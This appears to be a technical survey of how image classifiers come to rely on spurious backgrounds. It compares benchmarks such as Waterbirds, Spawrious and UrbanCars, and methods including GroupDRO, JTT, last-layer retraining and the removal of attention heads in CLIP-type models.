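For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used a text-to-image model to generate 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six scenes. They discarded pictures whose automatic captions lacked key words such as "dog". In the training images of the hard one-to-one version, bulldogs appear mainly in jungles, dachshunds on mountains, labradors in snow and corgis in deserts. The remaining training images show all four breeds on beaches, and make up 3% of one half of the training data and 13% of the other. This difference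 is meant to help training methods detect that the link between breed and scene is unstable. In the test images, bulldogs appear on mountains, dachshunds in snow, labradors in deserts and corgis in jungles. A classifier that used only the scene would get about 94% of the training images right (the 92% in breed-specific scenes, plus a quarter of those on beaches) and none of the test images.

The hard many-to-many version puts bulldogs and dachshunds on beaches and in snow, and labradors and corgis on mountains and in deserts. The test images swap the two pairs of scenes. Each training scene appears with only two breeds, so a classifier using only the scene would reach 50% accuracy in training. To do better, a model has to learn something about the dogs, but it can still combine that knowledge with the scene and fail when the scenes change. Lynch and colleagues picked the easy, medium and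 hard versions by how accurate an ordinary classifier was on them, and offer no theory of why one is harder than another. None of the methods they tested on a ResNet-50 exceeded 70% accuracy on the hardest version.

MetaShift is a collection of photographs tagged with what else is in the picture, and researchers build their own tasks from it. Papers use different test splits, even under similar names, so their results are comparable only if the splits match. Rammohan and colleagues use a split in which cats and dogs swap settings completely between training and test, and a linear probe on the largest DINOv2 model reaches 76.8% worst-group accuracy on it. In another study, which used an indoor/outdoor task with cats and dogs from MetaShift, a much weaker ResNet-50 reached 80.0%, which suggests an easier split.

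Rammohan and colleagues assembled MetaShift Animals themselves. For each of eight animals, they divided the context tags between training and test. Giraffes, for example, appear with the tags "tree", "man" and "dirt" in training and "ground", "wall" and "rock" at test. Different tags don't always mean different scenes, since a giraffe tagged "ground" may well be standing on dirt. The test contexts are new for each animal, but unlike those in Spawrious, they don't necessarily suggest a wrong class. With 73 animal-context combinations in training and 77 others at test, Rammohan and colleagues report accuracy on the worst class instead of the worst group.

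Each of the 8,000 images in UrbanCars has two cues, a background and a second object, each of which is either urban or rural. Together with the type of car, these cues define eight groups. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the dataset's creators used two cues because methods designed to remove one shortcut tended to make models rely more on the other. To test a single cue, Chakraborty and colleagues merge the eight groups into four. With ERM, worst-group accuracy was 55.6% for the background and 50.8% for the second object.

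In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and Liu and colleagues' ERM model correctly classified 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women. The spurious cue is gender, and no crop can remove it while keeping the hair, because the hair and face are part of the same head. CelebA therefore tests reliance on a spurious cue other than the background.

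### GroupDRO and Just Train Twice

Two training methods serve as reference points in nearly all later work. The older one, GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization), comes from earlier work on shifts in labels and data sources. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large neural networks and gave it a new training algorithm. The method replaces the average loss of ERM with the loss on the worst training group:

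$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group. When it processes an image from group $g$, it multiplies $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\eta$ is a step size and $\ell$ the loss on the image, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. It then updates the network with the image's loss multiplied by $q_g$. Groups with high losses gain weight, and the network learns more from them.

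This objective alone is not enough for a large network. A ResNet-50 with standard settings fits every training image in every group, so the worst training loss is already close to zero and the maximum in the formula has almost no effect. On CelebA, GroupDRO and ERM both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO reached 76.9%, against 60.0% for ERM. The gap was much larger when Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large weights, which kept the network from memorizing the rare images. ERM then fit the rare group poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%, while GroupDRO's rose to 84.6%.

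They also added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant they tuned. Small groups are easier to memorize, so their training loss understates their test loss more. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. After a wider search over settings, GroupDRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 63.7% for ERM. The average accuracy, weighted by training shares, fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Sampling all groups equally often, a much simpler method, gave 88.0% worst-group accuracy.

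Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from Liu and colleagues, does not need group labels for the training images. It trains a network with ERM for a limited number of passes and collects the training images that this network misclassifies. It then trains a second network on the same data, repeating the misclassified images many times. On Waterbirds, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%.

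The method works because the first network's errors are a rough substitute for group labels. The errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, a group that made up 19.1% of all errors but only 1.2% of the training set. When Liu and colleagues replaced each misclassified image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the choice of images within each group hardly mattered.

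Both results are now out of date. Rammohan and colleagues report 92.8% with an ordinary linear probe on the frozen features of the largest DINOv2 model, without group labels or any special training method.

### Who knows the group labels

The model is not given group labels for the test images, so no method can look up their backgrounds. The methods differ in what their developers know beforehand. To create group labels, someone has to record the background of each image as well as the object, and a developer who does this must already suspect that the background is a problem.

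GroupDRO uses group labels for all training images, while JTT uses them only for the validation images, to choose settings such as the number of training passes. JTT's worst-group accuracy still depends heavily on these labels. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, it fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds, below that of ERM tuned with group labels.

Chakraborty and colleagues use no group labels. Their method, ExMap, computes a heatmap of the image regions behind each prediction, clusters the validation images by heatmap similarity, and treats the clusters as groups. The table gives results on Waterbirds, all for a ResNet-50.

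| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | yes | yes | 91.4% |
| JTT | no | yes | 86.7% |
| JTT, tuned on average accuracy | no | no | 62.5% |
| ERM (Liu and colleagues) | no | yes | 72.6% |
| ERM (Chakraborty and colleagues) | no | no | 76.8% |
| Last-layer retraining with ExMap | no | no | 92.5% |

ExMap retrains the last layer on images from the Waterbirds validation set, which contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. This helps ExMap, so its result is weaker evidence that group labels are unnecessary than it first appears. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a developer would normally split off the validation set at random, which would leave it as imbalanced as the training set.

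Some methods avoid group labels but need other annotations. The method in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) learns to separate birds from backgrounds using 287 annotated images. An annotator spent a little over four hours marking the patches that show the bird. Neither such methods nor GroupDRO should be ranked in the same category as a linear probe that receives only class labels.

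Group labels are also much less useful when the training set has no counterexamples. If every cat is indoors and every dog outdoors, the worst group at test time has no training images, and neither GroupDRO nor reweighting can increase the weight of an empty group. Methods that remove the background can still help.

### Noise in worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is measured on few images. If a group has $n$ test images and the model's true accuracy on it is $a$, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For the 642 waterbirds on land and an accuracy of 95%, that is 0.9 points. A model that scores 96% on this group classifies about six more birds correctly than one that scores 95%. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, and Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points for their ERM result of 47.8%.

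Taking the minimum biases worst-group accuracy slightly downward. If a model's true accuracy were 95% on both groups of waterbirds, the lower of the two measured values would average about half a point below 95%, because chance makes one of the groups look worse. The bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the groups get larger.

The problem is worse when accuracy is measured on a subset of the images. Rammohan and colleagues compare three methods on the 58 Waterbirds images in which the bird is farthest from the centre. They report worst-group accuracies of 63.6%, 72.7% and 81.8%, but warn that these figures may be noisy. The figures match 7, 8 and 9 correct answers out of 11.

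Training choices affect worst-group accuracy even more than sampling noise does. Published worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for ERM with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet range from 6.7% to 76.8%. Sagawa and colleagues got the lowest figure by stopping after a single pass through the data, and Chakraborty and colleagues reported the highest. The weighted average accuracies of these two networks are 93.8% and 98.1%. An improvement over ERM is therefore weak evidence for a new method unless ERM was tuned as carefully as that method.

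Some images are also ambiguous. Chakraborty and colleagues show Waterbirds images that their method misclassified, in which people or other birds appear with the labelled bird. If a gull sits on the shore behind a pasted sparrow, "waterbird" is a reasonable answer. Such scenes limit the accuracy that even a perfect bird recognizer could reach, though we can't tell from these examples how common they are.

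Small groups make it hard to choose a model as well as to score it. JTT kept its accuracy on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to 119 images, but its accuracy fell to 76.0% with half as many. At that size, each group of waterbirds had about seven images, so a single error changed the group's measured accuracy by about 14 points.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several correction methods using little data and a very strong correlation, which they also kept in the validation set. They conclude that the validation set had too few rare-group images to choose models and settings reliably. They also tried replacing manual group labels with automatic clustering of heatmaps, which worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups very unequal. Methods based on explanations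 of the model's predictions generally did better than GroupDRO and last-layer retraining. However, Delzer and Bender applied GroupDRO to a network that had already learned the spurious cue, while Sagawa and colleagues used it from the start of training on the task.

### Disagreement between test sets

If worst-group accuracy measures how well a method handles spurious correlations, methods should rank similarly on similar test sets. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) checked this in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, using published results for 22 methods. Accuracies on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts. The best method on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, was the second-worst on NICO++. Exact ranks depend on the runs, though, and a different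 method came first on Waterbirds in Bell and colleagues' new experiments.

Researchers have proposed three requirements for a useful benchmark. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) should produce unequal accuracies across groups, since otherwise there is no failure to correct. Different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods much as other benchmarks with the same kind of difficulty do.

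To compare kinds of difficulty, Bell and colleagues introduce a statistic $K$. They train one network with ERM and another with a loss that weights each image by the inverse of its group's size. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. They take the images $X$ and labels $Y$ of the worst test group and compute

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X,\, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y \mid X,\, M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

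A large $K$ means that the reweighted network assigns much higher probability to the correct labels, which indicates that the spurious correlation made the task hard for ERM. $K$ rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. A measure of how useful the background is as a shortcut would be expected to change in this way.

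| Test set | $K$ | Spread of ERM accuracy across groups (standard deviation, points) | Best worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 87.8% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 87.0% |
| MetaShift (indoor/outdoor) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 80.0% |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 78.2% |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | 37.8% |

Waterbirds meets all three requirements, though part of its good result on the third may come from Citybirds, a copy with urban and rural scenes that Bell and colleagues made as a check. Citybirds has the same $K$ and the same kind of task as Waterbirds, so close agreement between the two is unsurprising. NICO++ has a negative $K$, which explains why its results disagree with those from Waterbirds. Its groups are hard for reasons that reweighting does not address, and it has little spurious correlation for a method to correct.

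ImageNetBG fails all three requirements as a benchmark with groups. ERM is about equally accurate on every group, and all methods score nearly the same. ImageNetBG uses the original images of ImageNet-9, the dataset Xiao and colleagues used to measure the background gap. That gap doesn't require groups, because it compares accuracy on images with matching and random backgrounds. A network can therefore have a large gap even if it is equally accurate on every group of original images.

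$K$ detects a harmful correlation only if reweighting can correct for it. When all training images follow the correlation, the two networks differ little and $K$ stays near zero, even if both depend heavily on the background. A low $K$ is therefore better evidence against the correlation being a cause when every group has a fair number of training images.

### Low worst-group accuracy without background reliance

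A classifier that labels every image "landbird" is right on 76.8% of the Waterbirds training images. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%, the same as that of a classifier that uses only the background, even though changing the background never changes its prediction. Real networks also favor the common class when the other class is rare. Waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common among the training images misclassified by the first network in JTT as in the whole training set (about half versus 22%), even though their background supports the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happened because waterbirds are rare. When they left these images out of the set that JTT repeats during training, worst-group accuracy dropped by 6 points.

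Lynch and colleagues cite earlier work in which balancing the classes alone removed most of the difficulty of Waterbirds and CelebA. Balancing the classes in Waterbirds leaves the correlation between bird type and background intact, since 95% of the birds in each class still match their background. If balancing still raises worst-group accuracy substantially, the rarity of one class must have caused part of the problem.

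Classes can also be hard for reasons unrelated to frequency or background. Bell and colleagues built a dataset of animals and plants from Europe and Asia, with the continent as the supposed cue. A linear classifier on pretrained features could not identify the continent better than chance, so the cue was practically useless. ERM accuracy still varied across groups, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points.

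Worst-class accuracy on MetaShift Animals is especially prone to such effects. The training set has 57 images of zebras and 1,188 of horses, while the test set has 2,230 zebras and 586 horses. A low score for zebras may reflect unfamiliar contexts, too few examples or confusion with horses. In one-to-one Spawrious, the classes are balanced, but each breed appears in only one scene at test, so the worst group is the breed with the lowest accuracy. Readers can't tell from this score alone whether the scene misled the model or the breed is hard to recognize.

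Comparing the same class on two backgrounds removes most of this ambiguity. In the ERM results of Liu and colleagues, accuracy on waterbirds falls from 96.3% on water to 72.6% on land, a loss of 23.7 points, and accuracy on landbirds falls from 99.3% on land to 73.3% on water, a loss of 26.0 points. The class is the same in each comparison, so neither its rarity nor its general difficulty can explain the loss by itself. Both classes lose about the same amount, which suggests that the background is the main cause in this network. The comparison works well on Waterbirds because the background in the test set does not depend on the individual bird. It is impossible on one-to-one Spawrious, where no breed appears in two test scenes, and less conclusive on natural photographs, where the animals differ along with their surroundings.

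## What a model's features contain and what its classifier uses

A new background lowered accuracy for both kinds of bird in the ResNet-50 trained by Liu and colleagues. Such a drop can occur because the features contain too little information about the object or because the final classifier gives the background too much weight. Worst-group accuracy is low in both cases, but the remedies differ.

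Suppose a model had only two features, $o$ for the bird and $b$ for the background, with positive values for waterbirds and water. A linear classifier computes $s = w_o\,o + w_b\,b$ and predicts "waterbird" if $s$ is positive. For a half-hidden waterbird on land, let $o = 0.5$ and $b = -1$. If both weights are 2, $s$ is −1 and the prediction is wrong. If $w_b$ is changed to 0, $s$ is 1 and the prediction is right, although the features are the same. If $o$ were 0, the features would contain no information about the bird for any classifier to use.

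### Refitting only the last layer

To separate the two explanations, researchers keep the features and replace the classifier. In 2022, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, did this with deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method that Kirichenko and others had introduced earlier that year. It works as follows:

1. Train the network with ERM on the ordinary training set, including its spurious correlation.
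2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. From held-out images with group labels, draw the same number from every group. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so a balanced set has at most 532.
4. Compute the features of these images and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 68.8% to 91.1%.

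The new last layer only computes a weighted sum of existing features, so it cannot detect a beak that the earlier layers did not encode. In the balanced set, each class appears equally often on land and water, so the background no longer predicts the label. The features must therefore have already contained the information that separates the birds, even though the original classifier used it poorly.

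The network may have acquired that information before it saw Waterbirds, because it was pretrained on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues therefore included satellite images and chest X-rays, which look so unlike ImageNet photographs that a network has to learn more from the task itself. The gains on these images were smaller. Worst-group accuracy on the satellite images rose from 31% to 42%, and part of that gain may reflect a change over time, because the held-out and test images came from later years than the training images. On the X-rays, the worst-group area under the ROC curve (where chance is 50) rose from 69 to 72.

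A DFR failure is weaker evidence about the features than a success. The features may contain object information that a weighted sum can't extract, or the balanced set may be too small.

Refitting the last layer also helps explain why GroupDRO, which trains on the loss of the worst group, beats ERM. Before refitting, GroupDRO reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 68.8% for ERM. After refitting, GroupDRO had 90.0% and ERM 91.1%. If GroupDRO had learned better object features, it should have kept its lead. Across four image and two text datasets, no robustness method beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points after refitting. Izmailov and colleagues had tuned GroupDRO's settings, but not ERM's, for worst-group accuracy, which favoured GroupDRO in the comparison. They conclude that GroupDRO's gains come largely from better weights in the last layer.

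Architecture and pretraining affected the features much more than the training method did. A strong penalty on large weights did not significantly improve the features on most datasets, although GroupDRO had needed one in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

### The same test on newer models

Rammohan and colleagues applied DFR to frozen DINOv2 models. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary linear probe. All figures are worst-group accuracies, except for MetaShift Animals, where they are worst-class accuracies.

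| Test set | ViT-S, probe | ViT-S, DFR | ViT-G, probe | ViT-G, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7% | 90.4% | 92.8% | 96.4% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7% | 74.9% | 77.7% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0% | 49.9% | 52.4% | 73.9% |
| MetaShift Cat vs. Dog | 56.0% | 54.5% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| MetaShift Animals | 63.2% | 72.0% | 75.9% | 76.6% |

On Waterbirds, the ordinary probes on the two models differ by 20.1 points, but the refitted classifiers differ by only 6.0. Most of the small model's deficit therefore comes from how the probe weights the model's features. The remaining 6 points probably come from poorer features.

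DFR did not help on Cat vs. Dog, but it raised the small model's accuracy on MetaShift Animals by 8.8 points. Both datasets are split so that the context tags of each class differ between training and test, so this difference alone does not explain why DFR failed on Cat vs. Dog.

CLIP's worst-group accuracy can depend heavily on the classifier alone. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested a frozen ViT-B on Waterbirds. With the same features, worst-group accuracy was 51.3% for zero-shot classification, 61.6% for a linear probe, and 24.5% for a probe trained on the version of the dataset in which every bird matches its background. DFR reached 91.3%.

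DFR needs group labels for the held-out images, and balancing the groups removes only the correlation those labels capture. If landbirds also tended to be photographed from closer up, the refitted classifier could still use a bird's size in the image.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

DFR first succeeded with convolutional networks, so these networks do not generally learn poor object features. Vision transformers could still be more robust under ordinary training. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning both kinds of network on Waterbirds with ERM. Their convolutional networks were Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are based on ResNets. Both kinds came in several sizes and were pretrained on either ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) or ImageNet-21k (12.8 million images).

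They also measured consistency by pasting each bird onto a water scene and a land scene and counting how often a correct prediction stayed the same when the background changed.

| Network | Parameters | Pretraining | Worst-group accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 million | ImageNet-21k | 89.3% | 93.9% |
| ViT-S | 22 million | ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| ViT-Ti (tiny) | 6 million | ImageNet-21k | 71.7% | 77.6% |
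| BiT, large | 211 million | ImageNet-21k | 80.5% | 92.9% |
| BiT, small | 24 million | ImageNet-21k | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| DeiT-B | 86 million | ImageNet-1k | 44.6% | 71.9% |
| DeiT-S | 22 million | ImageNet-1k | 46.7% | 74.3% |
| BiT, large | 211 million | ImageNet-1k | 60.3% | 77.8% |
| BiT, small | 24 million | ImageNet-1k | 63.5% | 78.7% |

ViT-B beat a convolutional network more than twice its size when both were pretrained on the larger dataset. With the smaller dataset, every transformer did worse than every convolutional network. DeiT has the same architecture as ViT but also uses different data augmentation, so the amount of data may not explain the whole drop from 89.3% to 44.6%. The large BiT model gained 20 points from the larger dataset.

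The transformers' lead also depends on the measure. ViT-B is 8.8 points ahead of the large BiT model in worst-group accuracy, but only 1.0 point ahead in consistency, which measures background reliance more directly. Much of the lead in worst-group accuracy may come from better recognition of birds. Consistency could also understate the difference between the models, because the pairs probably include birds from the training set. There are 11,788 pairs, the same as the number of photographs in CUB.

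In the 2024 journal version, Ghosal and colleagues put less emphasis on the comparison with convolutional networks and more on model size and pretraining data. They also found that newer transformers designed to withstand image corruption and adversarial attacks handled spurious correlations poorly when pretrained on a small dataset.

They also infer from a linear probing experiment that strong pretrained features alone don't explain the robustness of well-pretrained transformers. In their account, these models generalize better from the few counterexamples during fine-tuning. But an ordinary probe can't establish that strong features aren't enough, because it may give the background too much weight and score badly even on excellent features. The small DINOv2 model, for example, went from 72.7% to 90.4% without any change to its features.

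Later results also give little reason to think the type of network limits accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% on Waterbirds with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, using ERM followed by DFR, about the same as the 96.4% that the largest DINOv2 model reached with DFR.

### Models that barely pick up the Waterbirds correlation

Some recent models may hardly learn the correlation at all. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to use Waterbirds to test how well a method isolates spurious features. Their score was

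$$\text{SCR} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{decorr}} - \text{acc}_{\text{original}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{acc}_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{original}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on the correlated data, $\text{acc}_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data, and $\text{acc}_{\text{decorr}}$ is the accuracy after the spurious features are removed. They dropped the score because base-sized versions of DINOv2, a ViT and SigLIP (an image-text model similar to CLIP) did not seem to pick up the correlation, so the denominator was close to zero and the score was mostly noise.

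They reported no accuracies, but the results of Rammohan and colleagues suggest how this can happen. With the largest DINOv2 model, DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 3.6 points but average accuracy by 0.3 points, from 97.8% to 98.1%. A score based on average accuracy would detect almost nothing, even though some reliance on the background remained.

The observation doesn't hold for all models in these families. The small DINOv2 model clearly picked up the correlation, and so did SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP. In Zaazou and Thomas's tests, SigLIP 2 had a worst-group accuracy of 67.4% with a linear probe and 92.2% with DFR.

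### Model size in vision-language models

Larger models did better in most of the comparisons so far, but those models had classifiers trained on the task. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, examined zero-shot classification with 194 CLIP-type models that had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. The table gives the rank correlation of three properties with accuracy, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

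| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of image patches | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

UrbanCars is the relevant test for backgrounds because its two cues are the background scene and a second object. Model size had no significant correlation with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

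Larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Worst-group accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. Using a larger model is therefore not a reliable way to improve worst-group accuracy, but the nearly even split gives no reason to expect a decrease in any particular case.

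The choice of training data seems to matter more. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection of about two billion captioned images, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. The two groups of models may also differ in architecture, so Sarridis and colleagues go too far in attributing the gap to filtering alone. However, their comparisons between models with matched architectures also favored the filtered data.

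High ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

None of these figures measures background reliance directly. In UrbanCars, the text prompts describe urban cars as compact, sports or sedan cars, and country cars as trucks, jeeps or pickups. A model whose text vectors favour one class would also have low worst-group accuracy, whatever the background.

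### Removing attention heads that carry the background

DFR leaves background information in the features but gives it less weight. Other methods find the parts of the network that supply this information and switch them off.

They rely on the fact that a vision transformer adds each layer's output to the previous state. The final CLS vector is therefore a sum of everything the layers have added. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write CLIP's vector for an image $I$ as

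$$M(I) = P z^0 + \sum_{l} P a^l + \sum_{l} P m^l.$$

$P$ is the linear map into the space that images and texts share, $z^0$ is the starting CLS token, $a^l$ is what attention adds to the CLS token in layer $l$, and $m^l$ is what the feed-forward network adds. (The formula leaves out a normalization step, which they handle separately.) The attention term splits further into heads $h$ and tokens $i$:

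$$a^l = \sum_h \sum_i \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1},$$

where $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight from the CLS token to token $i$, $z_i^{l-1}$ is that token's state after the previous layer, and $W^{l,h}$ combines two of the head's learned linear maps. Summing over the tokens gives the contribution of one head. After multiplication by $P$, it lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors and can be compared with them.

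To test how much a component matters, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced its contribution with the average over many images. The component then adds the same vector to every image's representation, so it no longer helps tell images apart. Doing this to all feed-forward networks lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, and removing all but the last four attention layers also had little effect. For a ViT-L, that leaves 64 heads to examine.

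An algorithm labels each attention head with short texts from a pool of 3,498 descriptions. It picks the description whose direction captures the most variation in the head's output between images, subtracts that direction, and repeats the search on what is left. The top descriptions for one head included "Urban subway station" and "Tranquil boating on a lake", while other heads responded to colours, shapes or the number of objects.

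For Waterbirds, they read these labels, chose the heads that specialize in locations, and replaced those heads' contributions with averages. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

| CLIP model | Worst group before | Random heads removed | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
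| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

With ViT-L, worst-group accuracy rose by 25.2 points, while the best random removal, the control, raised it by 10.0 points. The gain over the control is 15.2 points for ViT-L and 5 to 6 points for the other two models. The "before" column also shows no steady improvement with model size, which agrees with the UrbanCars results.

The method measures only what a head adds directly to the final vector. If an early head writes information about the lake into a token and a later head reads it, the formula counts that information as part of the later head's contribution.

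### Heads in models without a text encoder

DINOv2 and DeiT have no text encoder, so their heads can't be compared directly with text descriptions. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) solves this by fitting one linear map for each component, so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image. A penalty keeps the maps close to rotations, which preserve the relative size of the features within a component.

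They found that heads rarely have a single role, since a component may carry several features and it may take several components to represent a single feature. They therefore scored how closely each component follows a given feature, such as location, instead of labelling heads by hand. On Waterbirds, they removed the ten components that were most specific to location compared with the class "bird".

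| Model | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average of groups before | Average of groups after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7% | 74.4% | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% | 87.4% | 91.3% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 93.8% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% | 98.3% | 98.6% |

Swin and MaxViT are transformers with other attention patterns. Worst-group accuracy and average accuracy rose in all six models. DINOv2's high starting value supports what Dhimoila and colleagues observed, that a base-sized DINOv2 barely picks up the correlation. These figures are not comparable with those from other papers, because Balasubramanian and colleagues rebuilt Waterbirds without background photographs that already contained birds.

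### Finding the biased heads from errors

*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) identifies spurious attention heads without hand labels or a list of location words. It takes images in which bird and background conflict, and compares those that CLIP misclassifies with those it classifies correctly. It treats heads that stand out in the errors as spurious and heads that stand out in the correct predictions as carrying the class. It then replaces the spurious heads' outputs with averages and strengthens the class heads along directions obtained from a language model's list of visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds.

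| CLIP model | Zero-shot | Heads labelled by hand | Yeo and colleagues, true groups | Yeo and colleagues, predicted groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 62.3% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| ViT-L | 44.5% | 61.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| ViT-H | 50.3% | 58.7% | 71.3% | 73.7% |

The third column shows a rerun of the method of Gandelsman and colleagues. It gave 61.8% for ViT-L, compared with the 72.9% they had reported, so the result of removing heads may depend heavily on who labels them and on other details of the setup. The last column shows results with CLIP's own predictions in place of the true background labels. This worked for the two larger models but lowered ViT-B's score by more than 11 points.

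Removing the spurious heads accounts for only part of these gains. Yeo and colleagues found that it improved on zero-shot classification, but by less than strengthening the class heads did.

The method made little difference on natural photographs. When Yeo and colleagues reused the heads found on Waterbirds for CounterAnimal, accuracy on animals in uncommon settings rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points. This small gain fits the earlier estimates that backgrounds cause only a small part of the errors on CounterAnimal, but it may also be because different heads matter for other animals.

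Yeo and colleagues also distinguish attention heads that encode the background from heads that link the background to the class. When CLIP had to name the background instead of the bird, removing an encoding head lowered accuracy much more than removing a linking head. Removing the linking heads also did little harm when CLIP had to name both the bird and the background. In principle, a developer could therefore weaken the association and keep most of the information about the scene. The researchers found no such separation for gender bias, where the same heads did both.

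### Background as a separate part of the sum

In models trained on images and captions, the background may also be separable in the final vector itself. Zaazou and Thomas computed the vectors of an object alone ($v_a$), a background alone ($v_b$) and the two pasted together ($v_{a,b}$), and measured

$$S = \cos\big(v_{a,b},\; v_a + v_b\big).$$

A value of 1 means that the whole scene's vector points in the same direction as the sum of its parts. Over 300,000 composite images, $S$ averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for supervised ViTs and 0.66 for DINOv2 (all of size B). These values probably overstate how separate the parts are, because the vectors of natural images in models like CLIP all lie within a narrow cone, so even unrelated images have fairly similar vectors.

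If the sum holds approximately, averaging can cancel the background. Zaazou and Thomas paste one object onto $K$ random backgrounds and average the resulting vectors:

$$a \approx v_{\text{object}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\text{background}}^{(k)}.$$

As $K$ grows, the second term approaches the mean of all backgrounds, which is the same for every object and so does not help to tell classes apart. They then retrain the encoder to move the object's vector on any background towards $a$. They do not subtract one fixed "background direction", because each scene has its own vector.

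The table gives worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for linear probes on a ViT-B. The control network was trained on the same composite images but with ordinary class labels.

| Model | Training birds on matching background | Original encoder | Control | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95% | 61.6% | 82.7% | 92.1% |
| CLIP | 100% | 24.5% | 71.4% | 91.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 95% | 67.4% | 88.3% | 93.2% |
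| SigLIP 2 | 100% | 21.9% | 76.8% | 92.7% |

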